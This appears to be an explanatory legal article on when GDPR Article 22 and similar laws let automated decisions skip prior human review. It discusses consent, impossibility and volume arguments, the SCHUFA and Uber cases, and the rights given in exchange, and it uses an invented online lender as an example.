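# When automated decisions may skip prior human review: consent, impossibility, disproportionate effort and the rights given in exchange

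## Prior human review and when the law requires it

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person without anyone seriously considering the individual case. Lenders refuse loans this way, employers screen job applications, ride-hailing platforms suspend drivers, and public authorities determine who qualifies for a benefit. Because a mistake can leave someone without a home or a month's income, many legal systems require prior human review, in which a person with the power to change the decision looks at it before it takes effect.

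An organisation may be exempt from prior human review if the affected person agreed to a machine's decision, if a statute allows it, or if the organisation can argue that no person could check decisions at the speed or volume the service needs. In exchange, the affected person gets the right to have a human examine the decision after it is made, to comment on it and to contest it. How far these rights make up for the missing review is disputed, and depends partly on the wording of the law and partly on how people behave once they have the rights.

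The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides what to do with people's data is a "controller". "Deployer" is the plainer term for a controller that uses a system to make decisions about people.

### From data to refusal

In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) describes how an organisation collects data about a person, a model turns the data into a score, and a threshold applied to the score determines the outcome.

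In an invented example, applicants to an online lender fill in a form with their income, job, address and debts, and the lender adds a report from a credit agency. The lender's model is a formula that its developers fitted to the records of past borrowers. It estimates the chance that an applicant will repay, based on how people with similar records behaved. Managers have set a threshold, perhaps 85%, and anyone who scores below it gets a refusal within seconds. People used their judgement to choose the data, the formula and the threshold, but nobody assesses the individual applicant before the decision.

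Automated decision-making does not have to involve sophisticated technology. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, counts fixed rules and ordinary programmed logic as automated decision-making alongside machine learning.

Each link can go wrong. The credit report may contain a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. The model may underrate freelancers because few of them appear in the old records. The threshold may be slightly too high for a type of loan the managers didn't consider when they chose it.

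Suppose the lender receives 100,000 online applications a year and its system refuses 30,000 of them. Of those refusals, 1,500, or 5%, are wrong, meaning that a careful person with the full file would have lent the money. These figures are illustrative, and they leave out loans that the system wrongly grants, which mostly hurt the lender. Nobody at the lender knows which 1,500 refusals are wrong, so to find them all by prior human review, staff would have to open all 30,000 files, twenty for every mistake.

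### Where a person can enter

A lender's staff can test the model before it goes live, examine each refusal while it is still a proposal, review a refusal when the applicant asks for a human, or check a sample of last year's refusals for patterns. The EDPS regards live operation as the most consequential time for oversight, because an operator can still step in before the output takes effect.

In the lender's case, testing at the design stage might reveal that the model underrates freelancers, but not that one applicant's report contains a stranger's debt. An audit in January can find the same pattern and improve the model, but by then an applicant refused last March has borrowed elsewhere on worse terms or gone without. Review on request reaches the individual only if she knows a machine refused her, suspects a mistake and asks for it.

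Prior review has a clear advantage in timing. But it depends on the reviewer sometimes disagreeing with the machine, and people who work with automated systems tend to accept the output (automation bias). The EDPS says that adding a human to the process does not in itself produce better outcomes, and it warns against using the human to deflect responsibility for what the system does.

### Where the rule came from

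According to Rijo, France's data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing a decision that involved assessing someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea beyond the courts, but framed it as an individual's right not to be subject to automated decisions rather than a ban on the decision-maker. Much of the later argument about Article 22 stems from that change of wording.

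Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, trace the Directive to the European Commission's fear, around 1990, that diverging national privacy laws would hinder the single market. They write that few companies complied with it because the fines were paltry. The GDPR, adopted in 2016 and applicable since May 2018, kept the rule as Article 22 and introduced much larger fines. Hoofnagle and colleagues read the new law as a clear policy preference for keeping humans in the loop when governments and technology companies hoped to remove them.

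Other countries have since written their own versions. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) describes section 37 of Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023, which applies under the same conditions and gives people the same rights to obtain human intervention, comment on the decision and contest it.

### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

Under the basic rule in **Paragraph 1**, a person has "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, divided this rule into three conditions, and the rule applies only if all three hold: a decision exists, automated processing alone produced it, and its effects on the person are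 legal or similarly significant. Most lawyers know the case as the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved.

A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual position; Rijo gives the cancellation of a contract and the refusal of a social benefit as examples. An effect of similar weight is harder to define. Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the GDPR, mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. The invented lender's 30,000 refusals match the credit example. Most online advertising does not have a strong enough effect to qualify. Paragraph 1 is not limited to unfavourable decisions, so it arguably also covers the 70,000 approvals, each of which leads to a contract, though it is the refused applicants who have a reason to complain.

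Paragraph 1 requires prior human review only by implication, since it covers decisions in which no person had a real part. If someone takes a meaningful part before the outcome takes effect, the decision is no longer solely automated and the rest of the article does not apply. A deployer that does not want to involve anyone must rely on paragraph 2.

Paragraph 2 contains only three exemptions. The decision may be necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. EU or national law may authorise it, provided that law also lays down suitable safeguards. Or the decision may be based on the person's explicit consent. Impossibility and disproportionate effort are not exemptions, so a lender that considers prior review unworkable or too expensive has to argue that one of the three applies, usually that automation is necessary for the contract.

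A decision exempt from paragraph 1 must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. The CJEU points out that any processing of personal data must follow the regulation's general principles, including accuracy, and have its own lawful basis under Article 6. The lender may qualify for the contract exemption and still break the law by scoring people on outdated debt records.

Under paragraph 3, a deployer that relies on contract or consent for an exemption must provide suitable safeguards, including at least the three substitute rights of human intervention, comment and contest. Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions that a statute authorises, because there the statute must contain the safeguards. But the CJEU, reading the article together with recital 71, held that the safeguards in such a statute must include at least the same rights, along with sound statistical methods and measures to limit errors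 and discrimination.

Recital 71 goes further than the article. It lists a right to an explanation of the decision, which paragraph 3 leaves out, and states that such decisions should not concern a child. According to *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the law firm Hunton's summary of the draft guidance, European regulators still accepted automated decisions about children in certain circumstances, for instance to protect a child's welfare.

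**Paragraph 4** sets stricter rules for sensitive data: health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. A solely automated decision may use such data only if the person has explicitly consented to that use, or if a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. Contractual necessity alone is therefore never enough. Even if the lender had a strong argument that the loan contract requires automation, it would need an applicant's explicit consent for its model to consider her medical history.

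Separate articles of the GDPR also require deployers to disclose that they make automated decisions of this kind and to give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Without this information, a refused applicant might never learn that there was anything to contest.

### When a decision is "solely" automated

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. A deployer therefore can't avoid the need for an exemption just by putting an employee somewhere in the process and calling the decision human. The Working Party brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed the guidelines in May 2018. According to Hunton's summary, oversight counts only if the reviewer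 has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

Suppose the lender hires a clerk to review refusals before they are sent. Over 250 working days, 30,000 refusals come to 120 a day. If the clerk sees only a name, a score and a confirm button, and clears each day's batch quickly, the decisions are still solely automated and the lender still needs an exemption. If the clerk opens the file, calls an applicant about an unusual debt and sometimes grants the loan, then the clerk is making the decision with the system's help, and Article 22 no longer applies to it.

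Many real arrangements fall between these two. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after reading a computer's assessment of the customer. That decision is formally only partly automated, but he argues that in practice many of the risks are the same as with full automation, because a computer's recommendation seems infallible and following it is a convenient way for the employee to avoid responsibility. Others he quotes add that the employee may lack the time, context or skills to do more than rubber-stamp the recommendation.

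The police in Durham, in the north of England, had this problem with a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about each suspect, but the EDPS reports that in practice they frequently followed the tool's rating. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such cases, and recommends that deployers presume a system is deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. The briefing expressly does not interpret the law, so this is advice on how to run a system and does not define "solely". But it is consistent with the regulators' test, which also depends on what the reviewer actually does rather than on their job title.

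How often reviewers overturn decisions is some evidence of what they do. If a clerk reversed only ten of the lender's 30,000 refusals in a year, when 1,500 were wrong, the clerk missed at least 1,490 mistakes, and a regulator could reasonably ask whether any review took place. Outside an invented example, nobody knows how many refusals were wrong, so a low reversal rate could mean either that the system is very good or that the reviewer is doing very little.

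British law now requires anyone judging whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision came about through profiling, according to *Article 22A*, Mishcon de Reya's unofficial copy of the amended statute.

### When the score is the decision

The token-review test assumes that one organisation both runs the system and takes the decision. But in credit, a specialist agency often calculates the score and a bank buys it, so each can claim that the other makes the decision.

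SCHUFA is such an agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA sent her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She took the authority to court in Wiesbaden, and the judges asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself count as an automated decision under Article 22. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that it could. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, more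 than five years after the GDPR began to apply.

The CJEU considered the three conditions in turn. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. It was undisputed that the calculation was automated profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse loans to consumers whose scores are insufficient. When a lender draws strongly on the score in this way, the score plays the determining role, and producing it is already a decision with a significant effect on the applicant.

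The concern behind this was circumvention. If only the bank's final act counted, the agency could describe its work as mere preparation and would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22. The bank would owe her an explanation of the logic involved, but banks generally do not have that information, because the agency keeps it. Rijo reports that the Court has since addressed trade secrets as well, in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. It required deployers to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A deployer that relies on a trade secret must put the claim before the competent authority or court, and may not simply refuse to answer.

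The judgment means that the invented lender cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions by outsourcing its scoring. Suppose it replaces its own model with scores bought from an agency and has a clerk sign a refusal for everyone below the threshold. No person took part in calculating the score, and the clerk nearly always follows it. The agency is therefore taking solely automated decisions and needs its own exemption. In OQ's case, the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German legislation provided one, because the statute regulates the use of a score but not its creation.

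The judgment is less clear about how heavily a lender must rely on a score. It refers to drawing "strongly" on a score, to a "determining" role, and to refusal in almost all cases, but gives no percentages. A lender that refuses 95% of low scorers is surely covered by the judgment. One that refuses 60%, after its staff have read the files, probably is not, and many lenders must fall between the two.

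### A prohibition or a right to object

The ambiguity introduced by the 1995 Directive remains. Paragraph 1 is worded as a right, and people normally have to exercise a right. It can therefore be read as an opt-out, which lets a deployer's system decide about everyone and requires the deployer to involve a person only for those who object. It can also be read as a prohibition, under which solely automated decisions with significant effects are unlawful unless an exemption applies, whether or not anyone objects.

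If Article 22 is a right to object, the lender can use its system and review refusals only when applicants object. If one refused applicant in fifty objects, staff will look at 600 files a year, and the other 29,400 refusals will stand without anyone having seen them. If Article 22 is a prohibition, the lender needs an exemption before the first application arrives, and without one every refusal is unlawful, even when it is correct. Exemptions are important because of the prohibition reading, since under the opt-out reading they would matter only to the few people who complained.

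In October 2017, the Working Party's draft guidelines read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition. *Why we're concerned about the WP29's guidelines on machine learning*, a comment published by the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, objected that what had seemed a simple right to opt out had become a full-blown prohibition. It argued that this prohibition was broader than the GDPR's own provisions and could harm organisations that use automated decision-making at scale. Article 22's wording supports the opt-out reading, as does its position in the chapter on individual rights, next to rights such as access that people exercise by asking.

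The structure of the article counts against the opt-out reading, under which a machine may decide unless the person objects. If silence were enough, a deployer would seldom need anyone's explicit consent. Defenders of this reading can reply that the exemptions mark the cases in which an objection fails. But then a person who had consented would lose the right to insist on a human under paragraph 1 and gain a nearly identical right to human intervention under paragraph 3. The article makes more sense if paragraph 1 is the general rule, paragraph 2 lifts it in certain cases, and paragraph 3 compensates the people who lose its protection.

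The CJEU took this view in the SCHUFA judgment, describing paragraph 1 as a "prohibition in principle" which the individual does not need to invoke. It relied on that description later in the judgment, when it concluded that scoring of SCHUFA's kind is prohibited unless an exemption applies. A litigant could still call the description an aside, since the question before the Court concerned the meaning of "decision", but a deployer would be taking a risk by planning its business around the opposite view.

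Regulators also enforce Article 22 as a prohibition. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, in a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed accounts where ratings stayed low. The authority found, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, that Uber had violated the prohibition of fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. If Article 22 were only a right to object, the authority would have had to establish which drivers had objected and how Uber had responded. Uber has appealed. According to Nairametrics, it told reporters that the fine was disproportionate, that it had ended the practices by 2022, and that its current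 policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions.

In its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, the European Commission proposed recasting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. Member states were also reluctant, and a compromise text from May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the wording of a right not to be subject to such decisions, though it kept a clarification that makes the contract exemption easier to use. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler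 compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 keeps its 2016 wording until those talks produce a law. Britain, which inherited the same article, has already replaced it, and since February 2026 has permitted most significant automated decisions if safeguards are in place.

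## Explicit consent to a decision without prior human review

A deployer may skip prior human review if the affected person explicitly agrees to let a machine decide. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), who survey more than 70 European rulings and regulatory documents in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, note that the GDPR added consent to the two grounds the 1995 Directive recognised for such decisions, contract and law.

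The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of someone's wishes. Under Article 22, consent must also be explicit, a term the regulation does not define. The main guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). It covers consent to any use of personal data, and most of its examples involve apps, newsletters and marketing, so applying it to an automated loan decision takes some interpretation.

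### What the person has to agree to

Consent is explicit if the person makes an express statement of agreement. She can sign a document, send an email, confirm on a recorded phone call or tick "yes" on a screen that also offers "no". The EDPB accepts "I, hereby, consent to the processing of my data" but not "It is clear to me that my data will be processed", which shows only that she knows about the processing. Pre-ticked boxes don't count, and neither does accepting the general terms and conditions.

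So when an applicant to the invented online lender sends off her form, she has not yet consented to a decision without prior human review. The lender would need to ask her separately, for example, "Do you agree that our system will decide your application without a member of staff looking at it first?" It must also be able to prove later that she said yes and what the screen showed her at the time.

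Consent must also be specific. An applicant who lets the system decide on her loan has not agreed to let it cut her credit limit next year or choose which advertisements she sees. A deployer with several purposes must ask for consent to each one separately, and again if the processing changes considerably. In January 2021 the Spanish data protection authority fined CaixaBank €6 million, partly because it relied on invalid, bundled consent to customer profiling, as Mike (2026) reports in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*. Article 22 did not apply because the bank's employees used their own judgement in credit decisions.

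For consent to be informed, the EDPB requires the deployer to tell people at least who it is, why it wants their data, what kinds of data it will use, that they can withdraw consent, and that it will use the data for automated decisions. The Article 29 Working Party adds that people must understand exactly what they are consenting to, including the consequences, but neither body specifies how much of the model an applicant has to understand.

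### How much the person has to know

The Italian regulator and courts spent almost seven years on this question in a case about reputation scores. Members of the web platform Mevaluate uploaded documents such as criminal record certificates, tax certificates and references. Consultants checked them, and an algorithm then turned them into a five-part rating for potential business partners to consult. Ratings ranged from A-A-A-100-100 at best to Z-Z-Z-0-0 at worst (Galli, 2023, *Rating reputazionale e diritto alla spiegazione*).

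The regulator banned the system in November 2016. A court in Rome lifted most of the ban in 2018, reasoning that the members had consented and that the market could judge whether the formula was good. Italy's supreme court, the Corte di Cassazione (2021), set that judgment aside. It held that joining a platform does not mean accepting an automated rating if the member cannot find out the algorithm's "executive scheme" and the elements it uses.

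The issue then became what an executive scheme is. At the retrial in 2022, the Rome court found Mevaluate's documents inadequate because members could learn from them which factors counted for more or less, but not how the system arrived at a result. Mevaluate appealed, arguing that the court was wrong to demand the mathematics, which members could in any case find in a European patent mentioned in the platform's rules. In October 2023 the supreme court recognised the members' consent as lawful and annulled the ban, as Rapisarda (2023) reports in *Autodeterminazione informativa e trattamento algoritmico dei dati personali*.

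The outcome suggests that people can give informed consent without a full plain-language account of the calculation, but they must at least be able to find out how the system works. Brutti (2024), in *Mito del consenso e rating reputazionale*, doubts that this protects them much, since a right to an explanation is not always an effective remedy. The case is also an indirect precedent, because the courts applied Italy's older privacy code and not Article 22, although Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna list it under the consent exemption.

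A Swedish decision offers a more practical standard. In March 2022 the Swedish authority fined the payment company Klarna over the information it gave customers about automated credit decisions. According to Mike, Klarna had to disclose the circumstances that always lead to a refusal as well as the types of data it used. The case concerned the general duty to inform, but an applicant can hardly make an informed choice without knowing that, for example, any unpaid debt means an automatic refusal.

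Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, argue that people can get useful information without seeing inside a model. In their example, a refused applicant learns that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. This explanation comes after the decision, too late for consent. But a lender could show the results for a few fictional applicants before asking for consent, much as the Article 29 Working Party suggests that motor insurers illustrate their pricing with fictional drivers.

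### Withdrawing consent after the decision

The EDPB requires deployers to let people withdraw consent at any time, free of charge and as easily as they gave it. A festival that collects consent with one click can't make people phone a call centre during office hours to withdraw it. After a withdrawal, the deployer must stop the processing that relied on consent and delete the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. Any lawful processing before the withdrawal remains lawful.

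This makes withdrawal almost useless against a single fast decision. Suppose an applicant ticks "yes" at 10:00, gets a refusal at 10:01 and withdraws her consent at 10:02. The lender may no longer run her data through the system, but the refusal stands, and she needs the substitute rights to reopen it. If the lender had approved her loan, she would still have to repay it, and the lender could keep the data it needs to administer the contract.

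Withdrawing consent has more effect when a system keeps making decisions about the same person. If a card issuer adjusts credit limits automatically every month, a customer who withdraws consent in March should have a person decide her limit from April. The issuer may not lower her limit to punish her for withdrawing, or switch to another legal ground by claiming that automation was always necessary for the contract.

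In the Mevaluate case, the regulator also complained of contractual penalties for members who revoked their permission to publish data about breaches of contract. The Corte di Cassazione did not rule on this point in 2021 because it had already decided the appeal on other grounds. The EDPB considers consent invalid from the start if people cannot withdraw it without detriment.

### Sensitive data need a consent of their own

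Suppose the lender's form also asks about illness, because people who fall ill miss payments more often. The applicant now has to decide whether the lender may automate the decision and whether the decision may take her health into account. The Article 29 Working Party treats these as cumulative conditions, so agreeing to an automated decision does not by itself permit the use of her health data.

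People can reasonably consent to an automated decision but not to the use of their health data, or the reverse. One applicant may be happy for a machine to assess her income and debts but not her diagnosis. Another may want the lender to know about an illness, because it explains a gap in his earnings, but only if a person reads the explanation. A single consent box would suit neither. Article 22 also covers only decisions made without human involvement, while the restriction on health data applies whoever decides. An applicant who chooses a human decision therefore still has to agree separately to any use of her medical history.

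This second consent can be freely given even when the product depends on the data. The EDPB gives the example of a company that makes sports goggles to a customer's prescription. The contract alone does not entitle the company to use the prescription, so it asks for explicit consent. Customers who prefer not to share it can buy standard goggles.

A deployer may need the second consent even if it never asks a sensitive question. The Article 29 Working Party cites research by Kosinski and colleagues, who combined Facebook "likes" with limited survey data and correctly predicted a male user's sexual orientation 88% of the time and a user's ethnic origin 95% of the time. A lender that analyses card payments could infer illness from visits to a pharmacy. Few applicants would expect that inference if the form only asked to see their bank statements.

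### The argument from waiver

The case for letting people consent rests on four premises:

1. Prior human review exists to protect the person the decision affects.
2. A person may give up a protection that exists for her own benefit.
3. She knows what she is giving up.
4. She gives it up freely.

If all four are true, a law that forces a review on someone who doesn't want one is hard to defend.

The first premise is only partly true. A clerk who reviews files may notice that the model underrates freelancers, and the lender can then correct it for everyone. If most applicants waive review, clerks see fewer files and may take longer to notice the pattern. But a proper audit of past refusals is a better way to find such patterns, and the lender still has duties of accuracy and fairness when applicants consent. The premise therefore holds well enough if someone does the audits.

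The Italian regulator considered Mevaluate's profiling so harmful to people's dignity that their consent could not justify it, while the Rome court thought private parties were free to organise such ratings. The GDPR takes a middle position. Someone who consents under Article 22 gives up human review before the decision but keeps the rights given in exchange. They can also waive protection only for themselves. Mevaluate let its members create negative profiles of non-members, and even the Rome court left the ban on those profiles in place.

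The third premise is harder to defend. To choose sensibly, an applicant needs to know what difference a human check would make to someone like her, more than she needs to know about the formula. In the lender's case, 1,500 of 100,000 applicants are wrongly refused, a risk of 1.5%. If 5,000 of the applicants are freelancers and they receive 600 of the wrongful refusals, their risk is 12%, while everyone else's is below 1%. A freelancer who consents after reading the average figure has accepted a risk eight times as large as she thinks.

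She can't work this out for herself. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people often cannot tell why a system made a decision about them, which makes it hard to know whether it discriminated. The lender could have staff re-examine a sample of refusals to estimate the risks, then tell applicants the result. Many might still not read it. The EDPB acknowledges that people face so many consent requests that they suffer "click fatigue" and stop reading them.

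People can still have good reasons to consent. Someone whose boiler breaks down in January may need a loan the same day. The Article 29 Working Party accepts that automation can make decisions faster and more consistent, with less room for human error, discrimination and abuse of power. An applicant who has met prejudice at a bank may trust a formula more than a clerk.

Applicants can also benefit from giving up prior human review. Suppose a human decision takes five days. Of the applicants who consent to an automated decision, 98.5% avoid a wrongful refusal and get their answer in seconds. The other 1.5% are wrongly refused but can ask for human review. If the reviewer is as careful as a prior reviewer would have been, these applicants get the right answer after five days, about when they would have had it anyway. This assumes that they suspect a mistake and ask for review, that the automated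 refusal doesn't sway the reviewer, and that the delay does no harm. A well-informed adult might accept those risks, which is a reason for a lender to offer a choice between automated and human decisions, but does not justify offering only automated ones.

### Why the human route has to stay open

The fourth premise fails if an applicant must consent to get the loan. Under the GDPR, whether consent is free depends heavily on whether a company makes a service conditional on consent to processing that the contract doesn't need. The regulation presumes that consent obtained this way is not free.

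If automation is necessary for the contract, the EDPB regards consent as the wrong legal basis, and the lender should rely on the contract exemption. If automation is not necessary, the lender may not insist on it, so consent works as a legal basis only if the applicant can refuse and still have her application considered. When she refuses, a person must take a real part in the decision, because any other fully automated process would need its own exemption.

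The alternative to the lender's automated system must come from the same deployer and be genuinely equivalent. The EDPB rejects the argument that applicants who dislike the system can borrow elsewhere. Their freedom would then depend on what competitors offer, and the lender would have to keep checking that competitors still offered it.

A lender could also object that the EDPB had extra uses of data in mind, such as advertising, and that its guidelines do not bind courts. The EDPB itself leaves very limited room for consent to be valid when a service is conditional on it. A court might be more lenient with automated decisions, but it would have to explain why consent that applicants could not refuse to give is evidence of what they wanted.

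"Genuinely equivalent" should mean the same loan at the same interest rate, judged by the same standards within a reasonable time. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank asks customers to let third parties use their payment details for marketing. Consent is not freely given if customers who refuse lose their account or, depending on the case, pay a higher fee. A surcharge for a human decision would be suspect for the same reason.

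It is harder to judge whether a faster decision is an acceptable incentive to consent. The EDPB allows some incentives. A shopper who withdraws consent to profiling may lose her personalised discounts if she still gets the general ones, but an app may not start working badly because its user withdrew access to her movement data. If careful human review takes five days, an instant automated decision resembles the personalised discount. But if the lender lets files sit for six weeks so that people give up and choose the automated decision, it is degrading the service for those who refuse consent.

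Staff may need to review only a small share of applications before a decision is made. If 90% of the lender's 100,000 applicants a year consent to an automated decision, staff have to decide 10,000 applications, or 40 each working day instead of 400. If 20% decline, they have to decide 80 a day. Consent can greatly reduce the volume of prior human review, but the deployer must still offer it to people who decline. A deployer that claims no person could make the decision therefore can't rely on consent, because it has no alternative to offer them.

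### Four people who might be asked

Consent is easiest to establish when the borrower's bank has a branch nearby. She can get an automated decision online in seconds or see an adviser, who offers the same loan at the same rate and decides within a few days. If the bank explains the difference and asks clearly, her consent to the automated decision is probably valid. It is doubtful if the nearest branch is two hours away or the adviser's loans cost more, and invalid if the lender is purely online and employs nobody to make decisions.

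A job applicant is in a weaker position, because she may fear that refusing will make her seem difficult. The EDPB considers it problematic for employers to rely on the consent of current or future employees, and accepts it only in exceptional circumstances, when refusing has no adverse consequences. Yet in 2020, according to Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, the data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg said that employers could let software analyse CVs and reject candidates only if the candidates had consented beforehand. Together, the two positions make it very hard for employers to automate rejections on the basis of consent. An employer would have to send the applications of those who decline to a human reader, judge them by the same criteria and on the same timetable, and preferably hide from the hiring manager which applicants had declined. An employer with 50,000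 applications is more likely to argue that automated sifting is necessary than to rely on consent.

A consent box in the sign-up process is close to worthless for a driver who depends on the platform for a living. This is so whether or not the law counts drivers as employees, because the EDPB recognises that imbalances of power also arise outside employment. In theory, a platform could let each driver choose between automatic suspension and a human decision. Because the relationship continues, withdrawing consent would give real protection to a driver who later changed his mind. But the platform has little reason to offer this choice when it suspects fraud, because dishonest drivers would choose whichever route kept them on the road longer. Platforms have a better argument under the contract exemption. When the Italian authority fined Deliveroo in July 2021, it agreed that the company could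 arguably rely on this exemption for its rider-management algorithm, but found that it had failed to protect the riders properly.

A benefits claimant usually cannot apply elsewhere. The GDPR's recitals describe free consent as unlikely when the deployer is a public authority, but the EDPB does not rule it out and gives the example of a landowner who needs permits from two authorities. She may let them merge her files, knowing that they will process the requests separately if she refuses. A benefits office could similarly offer a choice between an automated decision and a caseworker's. But if the caseworker takes six weeks and the rent is due on Friday, the claimant will agree to the automated decision even if she would prefer a caseworker.

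Estonia gives unemployment claimants no choice about automated decisions and does not ask for their consent. Its Unemployment Insurance Act authorises the state insurance fund to grant or refuse unemployment benefit automatically, after checking government databases. The fund must tell applicants that a machine made the decision, that they have a right to be heard, and that they can request an internal review.

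## When prior human review is impossible

Consent only works as an exemption if the deployer offers human review to people who refuse consent. Some deployers don't offer it and argue that no person could do the review. This argument is appealing because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

But Article 22 restricts what a deployer may do without a review, rather than requiring anyone to carry out reviews. A deployer that cannot have a person check a decision in time can postpone the decision, make a milder one, or leave it to a person from the start. So when prior review is impossible, it is still an open question whether the deployer should give up the review or the automated decision.

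Deployers also call review impossible for different reasons. There may be no time for it or too many cases, humans may be unable to judge the system's output, or the deployer may have built its process without any place for a reviewer.

### No time to look

When a customer taps her card, the bank's fraud system has a fraction of a second to approve or block the payment. Prior human review of the block is impossible because nobody can read and judge a transaction record in that time, however many staff the bank hires.

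Prior human review is impossible for this payment because the bank needs an instant answer. But the bank can wait an hour before it freezes the customer's account or reports her for fraud, so a person can make those decisions before they take effect. Suppose the bank handles two million payments a day and blocks 2,000 of them. If each block takes five minutes to check, the bank needs about 167 hours of work a day, or 24 people working seven hours each. Although their checks would come too late to help the customer at the till, they could stop a mistaken block from leading to a frozen account.

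Many blocked payments have no significant effect, because the customer pays with another card. A block that strands a traveller at a petrol station at night may be serious enough for Article 22 to apply, and no one could have reviewed it beforehand. Such cases are the best argument for exempting decisions that must be made too quickly for prior human review, but they are a small share of the decisions fraud systems make.

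Brazil's proposed law on artificial intelligence would similarly let a camera system pick out a face in a crowd within a second, but require human review before the police act on the match. The original text, the Brazil Federal Senate's *Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), allows the police to use remote facial recognition in public places only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation. Under Article 15, that law must require the responsible officer to review a match before anyone takes action against the person, such as an arrest.

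It also matters who set the deadline and what would happen if the deployer missed it. A shop can't keep a queue waiting while a bank employee reads a file. The invented lender's promise of an answer within seconds is mostly a selling point, and it could still lend if some answers took a day. A ride-hailing platform may need to suspend a suspected fraudster at once, but it can wait for a person to review the case before permanently closing an account over weeks of low ratings.

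### Too many cases

For any volume of cases, it is possible to calculate how many reviewers are needed. If a clerk needs 20 minutes to review each of the lender's 30,000 refusals, the job takes 10,000 hours a year. A clerk works 1,600 hours a year, so the lender needs seven clerks. The lender may not want to pay them, but that is an objection to the cost of review and doesn't show that review is impossible.

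Deployers can exaggerate the volume of work by counting decisions that nobody needs to review. The lender makes 100,000 decisions a year, but its system could approve 70,000 applicants automatically and pass only the proposed refusals to the clerks. The approvals would still need an exemption if Article 22 covers favourable decisions, but few of those applicants would want a human to review them.

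A large number of cases comes closer to making prior review truly impossible when the deployer also has little time. Suppose an employer receives 50,000 applications and must draw up a shortlist within two weeks. At five minutes each, reading them takes about 4,170 hours. One person can read for perhaps 70 hours in two weeks, so the employer needs 60 readers. A large company could borrow them from other departments, but a firm with 30 employees could not. The same number of applications may therefore make review impossible for one deployer and merely expensive for another.

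A shortage of qualified reviewers can have the same effect. If only a specialist doctor can judge a case and the country has 200 such specialists, a deployer can't solve the shortage by recruiting. The largest online platforms may not find enough reviewers even for work that needs no specialist. A platform that makes 500 million moderation decisions a day would need more than a million reviewers, even if each decision took only a minute. But most of those decisions remove or demote a single post, and few affect someone as seriously as losing a job would. The platform would need prior review only for the serious ones, such as closing the account of someone who earns a living there.

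### No human able to judge the output

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a model that combines 800 variables. No clerk can follow the calculation, so the lender argues that a review would be pointless.

However, a reviewer can find many of the mistakes that hurt individuals without retracing the calculation or understanding the model. A clerk who opens the file can see that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name, or that a gap in earnings came from parental leave. She can also call the applicant to ask.

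A human reviewer can check the facts and circumstances of a case but is much less able to judge the prediction itself. If the model gives an applicant an 84% chance of repaying and the threshold is 85%, nobody can tell from the file whether the true figure is 84% or 86%. A clerk who overrides the model on instinct may do worse than the model. The problem is greater with a fraud system that reacts to a pattern across thousands of accounts, because a reviewer who sees one account can neither confirm the pattern nor rule it out. Prior human review is still possible in both examples, but it catches fewer mistakes than its supporters might hope.

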